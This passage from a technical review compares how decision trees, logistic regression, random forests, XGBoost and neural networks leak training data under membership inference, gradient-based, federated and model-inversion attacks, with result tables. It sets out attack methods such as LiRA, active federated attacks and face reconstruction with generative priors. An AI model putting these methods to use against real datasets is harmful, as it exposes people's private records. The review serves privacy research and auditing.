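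Decision trees leak membership information because one record can change them a lot. Suppose a hospital adds a patient with an unusual combination of age, blood pressure and cholesterol. An unrestricted tree may grow a new branch for that patient, and its prediction there can jump from 0 to 1. Naive Bayes only updates its counts. If 300 of 1,000 heart-attack patients smoked, adding one more who smoked raises the share from 30% to 30.07%. Truex and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to this difference in sensitivity.

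The k-nearest-neighbours model leaked far less than the tree, even though it keeps every training record. Truex and colleagues used five neighbours, so a member's own record supplies only one of the five votes.

Logistic regression revealed more about who was in its training data than its reputation for simplicity suggests. On Shokri and colleagues' version of the purchase data, with 600 products and 100 classes, it has about 60,000 weights, several for every training record. A hospital model with 21 parameters has much less room to fit individual patients. The logistic regression model for the census data, with 14 features and two classes, is closer to that size, and the attack on it did no better than guessing. This pattern fits the idea that a model's capacity affects how much it reveals, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

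### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis pooled 1,910 attack scenarios from 42 papers and found an average attack accuracy of 65%. Half of the papers with experiments reported at least one result of 90% or more, so headline results can be much higher than typical ones.

The pooled estimates for attack accuracy, adjusted for other differences between the experiments, depend on how much the target model overfitted:

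| Generalisation gap | Neural networks | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Under 17.4 points | 56.3% | 70.5% |
| 17.4 to 34.1 points | 64.7% | 75.3% |
| 34.1 points or more | 78.8% | 77.2% |

A large gap adds more than 22 points to the attack's accuracy against networks but less than seven against trees, because trees already leak heavily when the gap is small. Badly overfitted networks and trees are about equally exposed. Networks that generalise well seem to leak much less about their training data than trees that generalise well, although the tree estimate in the top row comes from only three studies.

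Trees also leaked more than networks when the data had few records for its number of features and classes. On such data, attacks on trees were right 86.4% of the time and attacks on networks 70.9%, a difference of 15.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 25.4). Both leaked less when the data was denser.

In the meta-analysis's table for sparse data, regression models score 76.1%, which is only 5.2 points above networks. The meta-analysis also reports this difference as 18.5 points, which is probably a mistake. A difference of 18.4 points appears in its results for models with small generalisation gaps, where regression scores 74.7%, but that estimate comes from one scenario.

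### Nine tabular datasets in 2026

In *SoK: Challenges in Tabular Membership Inference Attacks*, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and five types of traditional model on nine datasets, including records of hospital patients, students and shoppers. They attacked the models with shadow models, LiRA and RMIA. Random forests, decision trees and XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, were the most vulnerable to LiRA and RMIA, while naive Bayes, logistic regression and neural networks were the least vulnerable.

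Most attacks barely beat guessing. Averaged over the six model types, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.59 across the datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it usually found between 1% and 3% of members. Some datasets are also small. The gallstone data left only about 40 patients for testing, so chance could easily move the gallstone results by several points.

The accuracies that Pêra and colleagues report for their models go a long way towards explaining the ranking. These are averages over the nine datasets, calculated from their figures. The last column shows what an attacker would achieve by labelling every correctly predicted record a member:

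| Model | Accuracy on new records | Generalisation gap | Accuracy of the correct-prediction attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.1% | 26.8 points | 63.4% |
| Random forest | 69.3% | 22.4 points | 61.2% |
| Decision tree | 57.6% | 19.9 points | 59.9% |
| Neural network | 72.5% | 14.3 points | 57.1% |
| Logistic regression | 72.0% | 11.5 points | 55.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 62.1% | 7.4 points | 53.7% |

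The three tree models have the largest gaps and also leaked most under the stronger attacks. XGBoost, neural networks and logistic regression were almost equally accurate on new records, but XGBoost's gap was roughly twice that of the other two. On these datasets, choosing a neural network over boosted trees would have reduced exposure without reducing accuracy.

The table also suggests that the models leak more than the sophisticated attacks detected. On a dataset of people's movements around Bangkok, the random forest correctly predicted 98% of its training records but only 53% of new ones. Guessing that a record was in the training data whenever the model's prediction was correct would give an AUC above 0.7, but LiRA's AUC was only 0.51. The shadow-model attacks sometimes scored well below 0.5, and one version averaged 0.39 on the same data. An AUC that low means the attack ranks members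 below non-members, so reversing its answers would make it better than guessing. Pêra and colleagues warn that weak attacks can create a false sense of privacy. Their results are better evidence for ranking the models by leakage than for measuring how much each one leaks.

They also looked at people with a unique combination of traits such as age, gender and place of residence. With XGBoost, RMIA flagged every such member in two of the three datasets. However, one of those datasets had only eight such people. The results also leave out the share of unique non-members that the attack flagged, and an attack that called everyone a member would score 100% too.

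Comparisons like this one are rare. Pêra and colleagues list 33 attacks from earlier work, counting methods for federated learning separately. Researchers tested 26 of them only on deep learning, seven on both deep and traditional models, and none on traditional models alone.

### What overfitting does and doesn't explain

The generalisation gap guarantees some leakage, because anyone who knows the true labels can use the correct-prediction attack. But two models can make the same number of mistakes and differ in how confident their predictions are for members, which the gap doesn't measure.

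In a random forest, for example, each tree trains on a random resample that contains about 63% of the patients. If the trees grow without limits, every tree trained on a particular patient returns that patient's outcome. Suppose trees that weren't trained on the patient predict the outcome correctly 60% of the time. The forest then gives the true outcome a probability of about 0.85 if the patient was in the training data and 0.60 if not. Its prediction is correct in both cases, so this patient adds nothing to the accuracy gap, but an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell the two cases apart.

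Boosting reaches a similar result in a different way. Over hundreds of rounds, the model can fit nearly all of its training records. XGBoost reached 100% training accuracy on six of Pêra and colleagues' nine datasets.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records, which reflects these differences in confidence. A model's owner can calculate that ratio without running an attack. But because it is an average, it can miss a few exposed people in a model that looks safe overall.

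Gradients can't be necessary for leakage, since trees leak without useful ones. Repeated passes over the data can't be necessary either, because a single decision tree doesn't revisit its records to adjust a fixed set of weights. Leaky models seem to share enough flexibility to fit individual records, and training that lets them use it. Limiting a tree's growth can therefore change how it ranks for leakage. Pêra and colleagues capped their trees at ten levels, which may be one reason they found less leakage than Truex and colleagues did.

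### Photographs

Networks seem to reveal much more about who was in the training data when they are trained on images. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report AUCs of 0.72 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 for CIFAR-100, using LiRA or RMIA with 254 extra models. Even on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, RMIA reached 0.75 with four extra models. Few of the tabular results from Pêra and colleagues come close to these AUCs.

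Networks do not necessarily leak more than traditional models on images. In Truex and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the attack on a decision tree was right 90% of the time. But a tree that learns directly from pixels classifies photographs too poorly to be a realistic choice for the task. If it gets every training image right and only a quarter of new ones, the correct-prediction attack alone is right 87.5% of the time. The tree's leakage therefore mostly reflects how badly it generalises.

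A useful comparison would require a network and an equally accurate traditional model trained on the same images, but such a traditional model seldom exists. High leakage from image networks may therefore be due as much to the task as to the model. Photographs vary enormously, many classes contain only a few hundred examples, and a classifier has to learn unusual cases to do well.

Purchase data is a partial check because it has many classes but no images. RMIA reached an AUC of 0.84 against networks trained on the 100-class version, so heavy leakage from networks isn't confined to photographs. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted trees trained on this data, and RMIA again worked better than the other attacks, particularly when no false positives were allowed. However, that experiment compared attacks rather than models, and the trees classified only 53% of new records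 correctly.

### Is the threat realistic?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that researchers overestimate the danger. They set five conditions for a genuine threat:

- Membership must reveal something sensitive, and the attacker must be able to draw that conclusion without ambiguity.
- The model must have a generalisation gap of no more than 10 points.
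- Its accuracy must be within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of the attacker's accusations must be correct when 10% of the candidates are members.
- The attack must be affordable, which in their view rules out training several extra models.

They review influential black-box attacks on deep networks and conclude that none meets all five. They didn't review attacks on traditional models, so their conclusion doesn't show which type of model reveals more about who was in the training data.

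To meet the condition on precision, an attack must flag members at least 171 times as often as non-members. On CIFAR-100, Zarifzadeh and colleagues' attack with one extra model flagged 2.06% of members and 0.01% of non-members, a ratio of 206, so it just meets the condition. In the city where only 1% of adults were hospital patients, the required ratio would be 1,881, and even LiRA with 254 models would not reach it. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 also tend to have gaps well above 10 points, so these attacks would probably fail the condition on overfitting.

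The first condition is harder to defend. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can be certain of a hidden attribute only if the training data covers the whole population, in which case everyone already knows who the members are. That reasoning makes sense for an attacker trying to work out someone's salary, but less sense for an addiction clinic, where being in the data is itself the secret, as they acknowledge. An employer could also reject an applicant on a strong suspicion, without being certain.

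The limit on overfitting also excludes models that people have good reasons to use. Only one of the nine XGBoost models that Pêra and colleagues trained without defences had a gap of 10 points or less, compared with four of the nine networks. Yet the XGBoost models were about as accurate on new records as the networks, so a hospital that compares models only by their accuracy on new patients would have no reason to reject them.

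## Does access to a network's gradients improve membership inference?

Access to a network's gradients has rarely improved membership inference much in practice. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute gradients that its outputs don't reveal, and these carry some information about which examples were in the training data. But the best attacks that use only outputs usually match or beat attacks that use gradients. The exceptions are when the attacker knows very little about the network's training, or already knows nearly all of its training data.

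These attacks use parameter gradients, which measure how the loss on one record would change if each parameter changed slightly. Because training minimises the average loss, it ends where the training records' gradients sum to roughly zero. In a model with few parameters, this happens mostly because the gradients cancel out, with one record favouring a higher weight and another a lower one. A large network can fit nearly every training record, which makes each member's gradient small. Non-members had no influence on training, so their gradients tend to be larger.

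### Logistic regression

For a logistic regression that gives a record x the probability p, when the true outcome is y, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla_w \ell=\frac{p-y}{p(1-p)}\times p(1-p)\times x=(p-y)\,x$$

In the earlier example with weights of 2 and −1, the model gives the record (1, 1) a probability of 0.731, so if the true outcome is 1, the gradient is (−0.269, −0.269). In membership inference, the attacker already has the record and its outcome, and the service returns this probability. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient without the model file, and the gradient adds no information beyond the output.

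The weights themselves could still be useful, but if the service returns exact probabilities, an attacker with black-box access can work those out too.

### What hidden layers could add

In a network with one hidden layer, the gradients also depend on the outputs of the hidden units, δ_k. With v_ki and w_k again as the weights into and out of hidden unit k, they are:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k}=(p-y)\,\delta_k,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_{ki}}=(p-y)\,w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,x_i$$

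Suppose a network has two hidden units, each with an output weight of 4, and predicts a 0.90 probability of a heart attack for two patients who both had one. For the first patient the hidden units output 0.9 and 0.1, and for the second they both output 0.5. An attacker with black-box access sees 0.90 each time. But each hidden unit's gradient is −0.036 times the features for the first patient and −0.1 times the features for the second, so if the two records are of similar size, the second patient's gradient is nearly three times as large.

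Differences like this may or may not be related to membership. Every entry in the gradient also contains the factor p − y, and therefore much of the information in the gradient's size is already available from the loss.

### The attack on pretrained networks

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018; final version 2019) introduced the best-known attack of this kind. For each candidate record, the attacker collects the parameter gradients of every layer, the outputs of the hidden layers, the network's final output, the loss and the true label. A separate small network processes each of these, and another network combines the results into a membership score.

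The attacker trains this system on known members and non-members. In the main experiments, the attacker knew half of the training set, which for CIFAR-100 meant 25,000 images. Three of the targets were CIFAR-100 networks that other people had trained and posted online. Nasr and colleagues trained the other two, one on Texas hospital stays and one on shoppers' purchases.

The table shows each attack's accuracy in per cent. The correct-prediction column gives the accuracy of the simple attack described earlier, calculated from the networks' accuracies.

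| Network | Accuracy on training / new data | Correct prediction | Black-box | Hidden-layer outputs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 99 / 44 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 89 / 73 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 / 82 | 59.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Texas hospital stays | 81.6 / 52 | 64.8 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Purchases | 100 / 80 | 60.0 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 73.4 |

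Gradients added 0.9 to 6.6 points to the black-box attack, while hidden-layer outputs added almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues explain that the early layers extract general features, which differ little between members and non-members, and that whatever the later layers reveal is already in the final output.

Their introduction makes the advantage look much larger than their results table does. It gives the black-box attack's accuracy on DenseNet as 54.5%, which would mean that gradients added 20 points, but the table gives 67.7%. The table is more believable, because an attacker could reach 59% just by guessing that every correctly classified example was in the training set.

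The black-box attack was also weak. On AlexNet and the Texas data, it did worse than the correct-prediction attack, which needs only the predicted label. The gradient attack also did worse than this baseline on AlexNet. So although these experiments show that gradients contain information about membership, they don't show that gradients improve on the best use of the outputs. The experiments also predate LiRA, which judges each record separately.

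Most of the information about membership is in the last layer's gradients. On AlexNet, an attack using only these gradients was 75.1% accurate, and adding every other gradient and output raised its accuracy to only 75.18%. Nasr and colleagues also found that as a network trained on the purchase data, its last-layer gradients shrank for members but not for non-members.

An attacker who doesn't know any members can also use this pattern. Nasr and colleagues trained a second version of the attack without membership labels. It sorts records into two clusters and treats the cluster with smaller gradients as members. Its accuracy on DenseNet was 71.2%, compared with 64.2% for an attack trained on a shadow model.

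### Watching a network during training

In federated learning, the attacker sees the network many times during training. Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on networks trained by four participants. The attacker was either the central server, which receives each participant's updated parameters, or one of the participants, who sees only the combined model.

A passive attacker only watches. An active attacker changes the parameters to increase the loss on a target record:

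$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\gamma\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x,y)$$

γ sets the size of the change. If another participant has the record, that participant's next round of training quickly lowers the loss again. Otherwise, the loss stays high. The server can also isolate a participant by withholding everyone else's updates, so that participant's model fits its own data more closely.

| Attack (accuracy in per cent) | AlexNet | DenseNet | Texas | Purchases |
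|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, passive | 73.1 | 72.2 | 62.4 | 65.8 |
| Participant, raising the loss | 76.3 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Server, passive | 85.1 | 79.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| Server, raising the loss | 88.2 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Server, isolating a participant | 89.0 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| Server, doing both | 92.1 | 87.3 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

The passive server's attack on AlexNet was much more accurate when the server observed later rounds of training. With five observed rounds, its accuracy was 57.4% when they were all among the first 25 and 85.1% when they were spread from round 100 to round 300. Nasr and colleagues suggest that networks learn general features early and unusual records late.

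Differences of a few points between the active attacks may be due to chance, because each test used only 100 members and 100 non-members. The federated experiments also don't isolate the effect of gradients. An attacker who sees five versions of a network could compare a record's loss across them, and Nasr and colleagues didn't report how well this comparison would work alone.

### The argument that the loss is enough

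Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that the best possible attack needs nothing from the target model except its loss on the record. They treat training as a random process that can produce many different sets of parameters, and assume that the probability of each set depends only on its total training loss:

$$P(\theta\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,z_i)\Big)$$

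The temperature T sets how random the training is. Under this assumption, adding a record z to the training data multiplies the probability of each set of parameters by $e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}$, after which all the probabilities have to be rescaled so that they add up to one. The evidence for membership is therefore:

$$\frac{P(\theta\mid z\text{ in})}{P(\theta\mid z\text{ out})}=\frac{e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}}{\text{average of }e^{-\ell(\theta',z)/T}\text{ over models }\theta'\text{ trained without }z}$$

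The target appears only in the numerator, and only through its loss on z. With T = 1, the numerator is the probability that the target gives the true outcome. If that probability is 0.90, and models trained without the patient give 0.50, the ratio is 1.8. A lower T means less random training, which leaves clearer traces of each record, so with T = 0.1 the ratio would be 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357.

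The denominator differs from one record to another, so the attacker has to estimate how models trained without a given record would perform on it, as LiRA does. The result therefore doesn't imply that a single loss threshold is enough.

Sablayrolles and colleagues also tested an attack that uses parameters and gradients. The attacker trains a second model without the record, then checks whether the target's parameters differ from the second model's in the direction that training on the record would have moved them. On logistic regressions that distinguished trucks from boats, the attack was right 57.0% of the time with 400 images, compared with 54.4% for a loss threshold. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. This doesn't contradict their argument, because the loss threshold was the same for every record. The attack doesn't work on neural networks because two networks can behave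 identically with their hidden units in a different order, so their parameters can't be compared directly.

### The inverse-Hessian attack

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption about how training produces parameters. The formula suits a special kind of training that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Most networks instead use stochastic gradient descent, which takes sizeable steps, each based on a small random batch of records. Because the randomness comes from the choice of records, it depends on the data and the shape of the loss. Suri and colleagues derive a new formula in which the probability of a set of parameters depends on gradients and curvature as well as loss. They conclude that the best possible attack requires white-box access.

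In their derivation, Suri and colleagues assume that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped around the point where training settles, and that the parameters have reached a steady state in which they fluctuate around that point. They also assume that removing one record doesn't change the curvature or the minimum loss. They expect this last assumption to hold for large datasets unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the records most exposed to membership inference.

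Their attack uses the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Multiplying a record's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far, and in what direction, the parameters would move if the record had more weight in training. Leaving out small terms for the penalty on large weights, the membership score is:

$$\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{1+\mu}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{1}{n}\big\lVert H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,z)\big\rVert^2+2\,\big(H^{-1}\nabla L_0(\theta)\big)\cdot\big(H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,z)\big)\right]$$

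Here λ is the step size, μ is the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next), n is the number of training records, and L₀ is the average loss over the other training records. The terms in brackets compare the distance from the network's parameters to where training would settle with the record and to where it would settle without it. The score is higher when the parameters are closer to where training would settle with the record.

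A simpler case shows why this works. If training stopped exactly at the minimum, the gradients of all the training records would add up to zero. An attacker who knew every other member could add up their gradients. The total would be zero if the candidate wasn't in the training data, and the negative of the candidate's gradient if it was. Real training is noisier, so the attack has to judge which possibility is more likely.

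Suri and colleagues compared the attack with LiRA on small models. The last two columns show the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Target | AUC, LiRA | AUC, inverse Hessian | Members found, LiRA | Members found, inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, odd or even digits | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Two-layer network, images of clothing | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
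| Two-layer network, purchases | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Four-layer network, smaller purchase dataset | 0.843 | 0.768 | 9.09% | 12.12% |

LiRA did better on the logistic regression, even though Suri and colleagues chose that task because it was likely to fit their assumptions. On the purchase data, their inverse-Hessian attack found more than seven times as many members of a two-layer network's training set as LiRA did. The four-layer result is less certain because they changed a constant that stabilises the inverse Hessian after seeing the attack's original results, an AUC of 0.691 and only 0.16% of members found. They say it is still an open question how to choose this constant before an audit.

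The inverse-Hessian attacker in this comparison also knows every other record in the training data. For a two-layer network on the smaller purchase dataset, the attack's AUC was 0.791 with all the other records, 0.733 with 90% of them and 0.577 with 20%. LiRA reached 0.743 without this knowledge.

Suri and colleagues gave two black-box attacks the same knowledge of the other records, to separate its value from that of the parameters. These attacks reached AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633. Suri and colleagues credit the parameters for the gap between these scores and that of the attack with parameter access. But ordinary LiRA, which lacks knowledge of the other records, scored 0.767 in the same test. Extra information shouldn't make a well-designed attack worse, so the two black-box attacks probably didn't use it well.

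There is better evidence that the parameters add information. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, LiRA and the inverse-Hessian attack each identified around 65% of members, but they gave the same answer for only 44% of members. Two independent attacks with those success rates would give the same answer for about 54%, so these two tend to identify different members.

The attack takes too much memory and computation to use on large networks. The two-layer purchase network has about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. DenseNet, with 25.6 million parameters, would need more than 650 trillion. An approximation avoids storing the Hessian, but it took 85 seconds per record even on the small network. Suri and colleagues present the attack as a way for owners to audit their own models, since they have the training data and may not want to set any aside for shadow models.

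### Newer attacks on image networks

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, developed an attack that needs neither shadow models nor a Hessian. It relies on a theoretical result about certain networks that classify all their training data correctly. If training continues, their parameters approach a weighted sum of gradients from the training records:

$$\theta\approx\sum_i \lambda_i\,g_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

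Here g_i is the gradient of the record's margin, the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest score for any other class. The attacker computes this gradient for every candidate and searches for the coefficients λ_i that best reproduce the network's parameters. Candidates with large coefficients are probably members. In theory, only members near the boundary between classes have coefficients above zero, like the support vectors of an SVM.

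The method needs a large network because each parameter supplies one equation and each candidate adds one unknown. A logistic regression with 21 parameters, for example, couldn't distinguish among thousands of patients. The candidates must also include roughly a tenth or more of the training data.

Golbari and colleagues compared the attack with LiRA on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

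| What the attacker lacks | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Non-members from the same source as the training data | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The proportion of candidates who are members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA did better except when the attacker lacked all three kinds of information. In that case, the gradient-based attack found more than twice as many members. It also did better on CIFAR-10 (2.76% against 0.55%) and CIFAR-100 (14.86% against 7.90%). Someone who downloads a network from the internet may well lack all three. However, part of the gradient-based attack's advantage comes from how badly LiRA's shadow models matched the target.

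In the same experiments, Golbari and colleagues tested gradient size directly, using it as a substitute for Nasr and colleagues' attack because that attack's code wasn't available. With all three kinds of information missing, gradient size had AUCs of 0.81, 0.93 and 0.85 on the three datasets, compared with 0.76, 0.89 and 0.83 for a loss threshold. But at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it found no more than 0.11% of members on any dataset, far fewer than LiRA.

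Recent reviews mostly treat white-box access as a minor advantage. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* says that the gains are sometimes "marginal" and that the final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. Jebreel and colleagues cite Sablayrolles and colleagues' result as one reason for reviewing only black-box attacks, but Suri and colleagues dispute the assumption behind that result.

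### Uses in auditing

Parameters can also help an auditor decide which models to test. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, trained networks of various sizes and calculated statistics from their weights, without data or gradients. One of these, the stable rank, measures roughly how many independent directions a layer's weights use, and it predicted LiRA's overall success better than the generalisation gap did. The stable rank can identify a risky network with little computation, but it can't identify the people in the training data.

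Audits of differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit how much any one record can affect the model, provide another comparison. Auditors measure the actual leakage by planting an unusual record and testing whether they can detect it. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the first audits to come close to the theoretical limit let the auditor control the planted record's gradients during training. Later audits came similarly close using only the finished model, and one of them planted an ordinary input image. A typical audit of this kind checks the model's loss on the planted record. But auditors choose records that are easy to detect, so the results describe the worst case rather than the risk to a typical patient.

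### Language models

Membership inference is harder on large language models, where many existing attacks are barely better than guessing when members and non-members come from the same source. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on these attacks using gradients in *G-Drift MIA*. Their attack updates the model's parameters with one gradient step that increases the loss on a candidate text, then measures how much the loss, the score for the correct word and the model's internal state have changed. A logistic regression uses these measurements to classify the text as a member or non-member.

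Ranjan and colleagues report that their gradient-based attack substantially outperforms attacks based on confidence or on comparison with other models. They tested it on three models with between one and four billion parameters, after fine-tuning them to memorise a set of questions and answers. The non-members were questions about events after the model's original training, or questions paired with false answers. A classifier could separate these from the members by detecting whether an answer fits what the model learned in its original training, without learning anything about membership. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on half of a set of true, equally familiar facts and use the other half as non-members.

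## Can training data be reconstructed from a finished model?

Attackers can recover actual training records from some finished models, and the easiest targets are traditional models. A k-nearest-neighbours model contains its training records, and a random forest can hold enough information to reconstruct them. Researchers have also recovered training images from neural networks, but only from small networks or with a lot of outside knowledge. The best-known pictures in this literature are faces that attackers produced from face-recognition networks, and these aren't training records.

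An attacker attempting reconstruction is missing some or all of the record, whereas in membership inference the attacker already has it. A reconstruction attack may aim to recover one hidden attribute, a typical input for a class, or a real patient's whole record, and only the last of these is a training record.

### Inferring one hidden attribute

BigML, an online machine-learning service, let customers publish decision trees for others to use. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked two of them in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). One predicted how people like their steak cooked, using a survey that also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other predicted how happy people were in their marriages, using a survey that also asked whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The attacker knew most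 of a respondent's other answers and tried to infer the answer to the sensitive question.

Neither the black-box nor the white-box attack needs a gradient. The black-box attack fills in each possible answer and checks the tree's prediction. It picks the answer that best fits what the respondent said about steak or marriage, allowing for how common each answer is and how often the tree makes mistakes. The white-box attack also uses the counts of training respondents who followed each path through the tree, which BigML included in the download.

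| Attack (per cent) | Steak: accuracy | Steak: precision | Steak: share of "yes" found | Marriage: accuracy | Marriage: precision | Marriage: share of "yes" found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 86.4 | 100 | 21.1 | 80.3 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Black-box | 85.8 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 1.0 |
| Always answer "no" | 82.9 | – | 0 | 82.0 | – | 0 |

In the steak survey, 57 people had admitted cheating, and each attack found 12 of them. The white-box attack accused nobody falsely, while the black-box attack accused two people. In the marriage survey, the white-box attack found only about 20 of some 3,200 people, again with no false accusations. (An attack that makes no false accusations can't be less accurate than always answering "no", so the 82.0% in the last row is probably a misprint for 80.2%.)

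Some of this success could come from ordinary correlations. If people who smoke and gamble are more likely to cheat, an attacker could make the same guess about someone who wasn't in the training data. To check, Fredrikson and colleagues trained new trees on random halves of the data. The attacks' precision was up to 70 points higher for people in the training half than for everyone else, so the trees were leaking information about particular respondents.

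Later work was less encouraging for attackers. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack on neural networks, SVMs, logistic regressions and random forests. The attacker fills in an incomplete record with each possible value, then uses a membership attack to judge which version was in the training data. The attack did negligibly better than guessing, even on badly overfitted models that were vulnerable to ordinary membership inference.

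To infer an exact attribute, a membership attack has to tell a training record from a near-copy. If a patient's cholesterol is 240, a logistic regression gives almost the same prediction at 239, and the loss is low for both. Zhao and colleagues prove that an attacker who can't make such fine distinctions can't infer exact attributes either. The attacker could still often get close to the true value, which may be enough for an attribute like cholesterol, and the guesses got closer as overfitting increased.

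The two results are compatible because an attack with a small average advantage can still expose some people's secrets. On the steak survey, the white-box attack was only 3.5 percentage points more accurate than always answering "no", but the attacker learned 12 people's secret with certainty.

### Producing a typical face

Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked classifiers that recognise faces. They trained three models on a set of black-and-white photographs of 40 people, with seven training photos of each person. The attacker has a person's name and starts from a blank image. Each step changes all 10,304 pixels in the direction that most increases the model's confidence in that name:

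$$x\leftarrow x+\lambda\,\nabla_x f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

Here λ is the step size and the gradient is the input gradient. The simplest of the three models was softmax regression, which is logistic regression extended to more than two classes. Fredrikson and colleagues count it as a simple neural network, but by this report's definitions it is a traditional model.

| Model | Error on new photos | Time per face | Steps | Resulting image |
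|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 | Sharp, recognisable features |
| Network with one hidden layer | 4.2% | 21.6 minutes | 3,096 | Faint outline of the features |
| Network with two hidden layers | 3.3% | 11.5 minutes | 4,729 | Much blurrier |

Softmax regression, the traditional model, gave the best pictures and was about 500 to 900 times faster than the neural networks. It has one weight per pixel for each person, so the search keeps moving in roughly the same direction and soon finishes. The weights also tend to resemble the person, because training builds them up from the photos. In a neural network, the search direction changes as the image changes, and the network can assign high confidence to many images that look nothing like a face.

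Fredrikson and colleagues tested the quality of the reconstructed images by paying online workers to match each one to one of five photographs, or to say that the person wasn't there. For softmax regression, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% when the person was among the five. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The workers did worse with images from the two networks, but still at least twice as well as guessing.

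The photographs in this test weren't in the training data, so the workers were recognising a person rather than a particular photo. The attack breached privacy because each class was one person, so a typical image for a class was bound to look like that person.

An attacker with black-box access needs about 20,600 queries to estimate each gradient by finite differences. On softmax regression, the resulting images looked identical to the white-box ones. On the two networks, reconstructing one face would have taken 50 to 80 days at 70 milliseconds per query. Rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 made the softmax faces unrecognisable.

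Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reduced the number of queries needed. They first copied the softmax model, using 41,216 queries to estimate its 412,160 weights, and then ran the white-box attack on the copy. The reconstructed faces were visually indistinguishable from those produced with the original model. They estimated that attacking the service directly would take about 800,000 queries for all 40 faces, roughly 20 times as many.

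Copying the model first may save more queries than the estimate suggests. The estimate allows 20,600 queries per face, enough for only one gradient, but the white-box attack took 5.6 steps on average. At that rate, the direct attack would need about 4.6 million queries, more than 100 times as many as copying the model. The method depends on the target being easy to copy, as softmax regression is.

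### Faces from deep networks

The 2015 attack fails on larger networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three deep networks that recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The resulting images were meaningless patterns. The target networks classified them as the right people, but a separate classifier, which the researchers used to judge the results, never did.

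Zhang and colleagues fixed this by restricting the search to realistic faces. They first trained a generative adversarial network, which has two parts. A generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D scores how real the image looks. Both learned from public photographs that didn't include any of the people under attack. The attacker then searches for the list of numbers whose face the target network most confidently identifies as person y:

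$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\Big[-D(G(z))-\lambda\log C_y\big(G(z)\big)\Big]$$

C_y is the target network's probability for that person, and λ, set at 100, balances a convincing identity against a realistic picture. The gradient passes back through the target network and then through the generator, so the attacker adjusts a short list of numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

This knowledge of what faces look like is called a generative prior. To see how much it achieves without help from the target, Zhang and colleagues also produced images using the prior alone. They repeated the test for attackers who start with a damaged photo of the person. For the most vulnerable of the three networks, the separate classifier named the right person this often:

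| What the attacker starts with | Prior alone | Prior and target network |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person's identity | 0% | 46% |
| A blurred photo | 6% | 51% |
| A photo with the centre of the face masked | 34% | 82% |
| A photo with all the identifying features masked | 20% | 64% |

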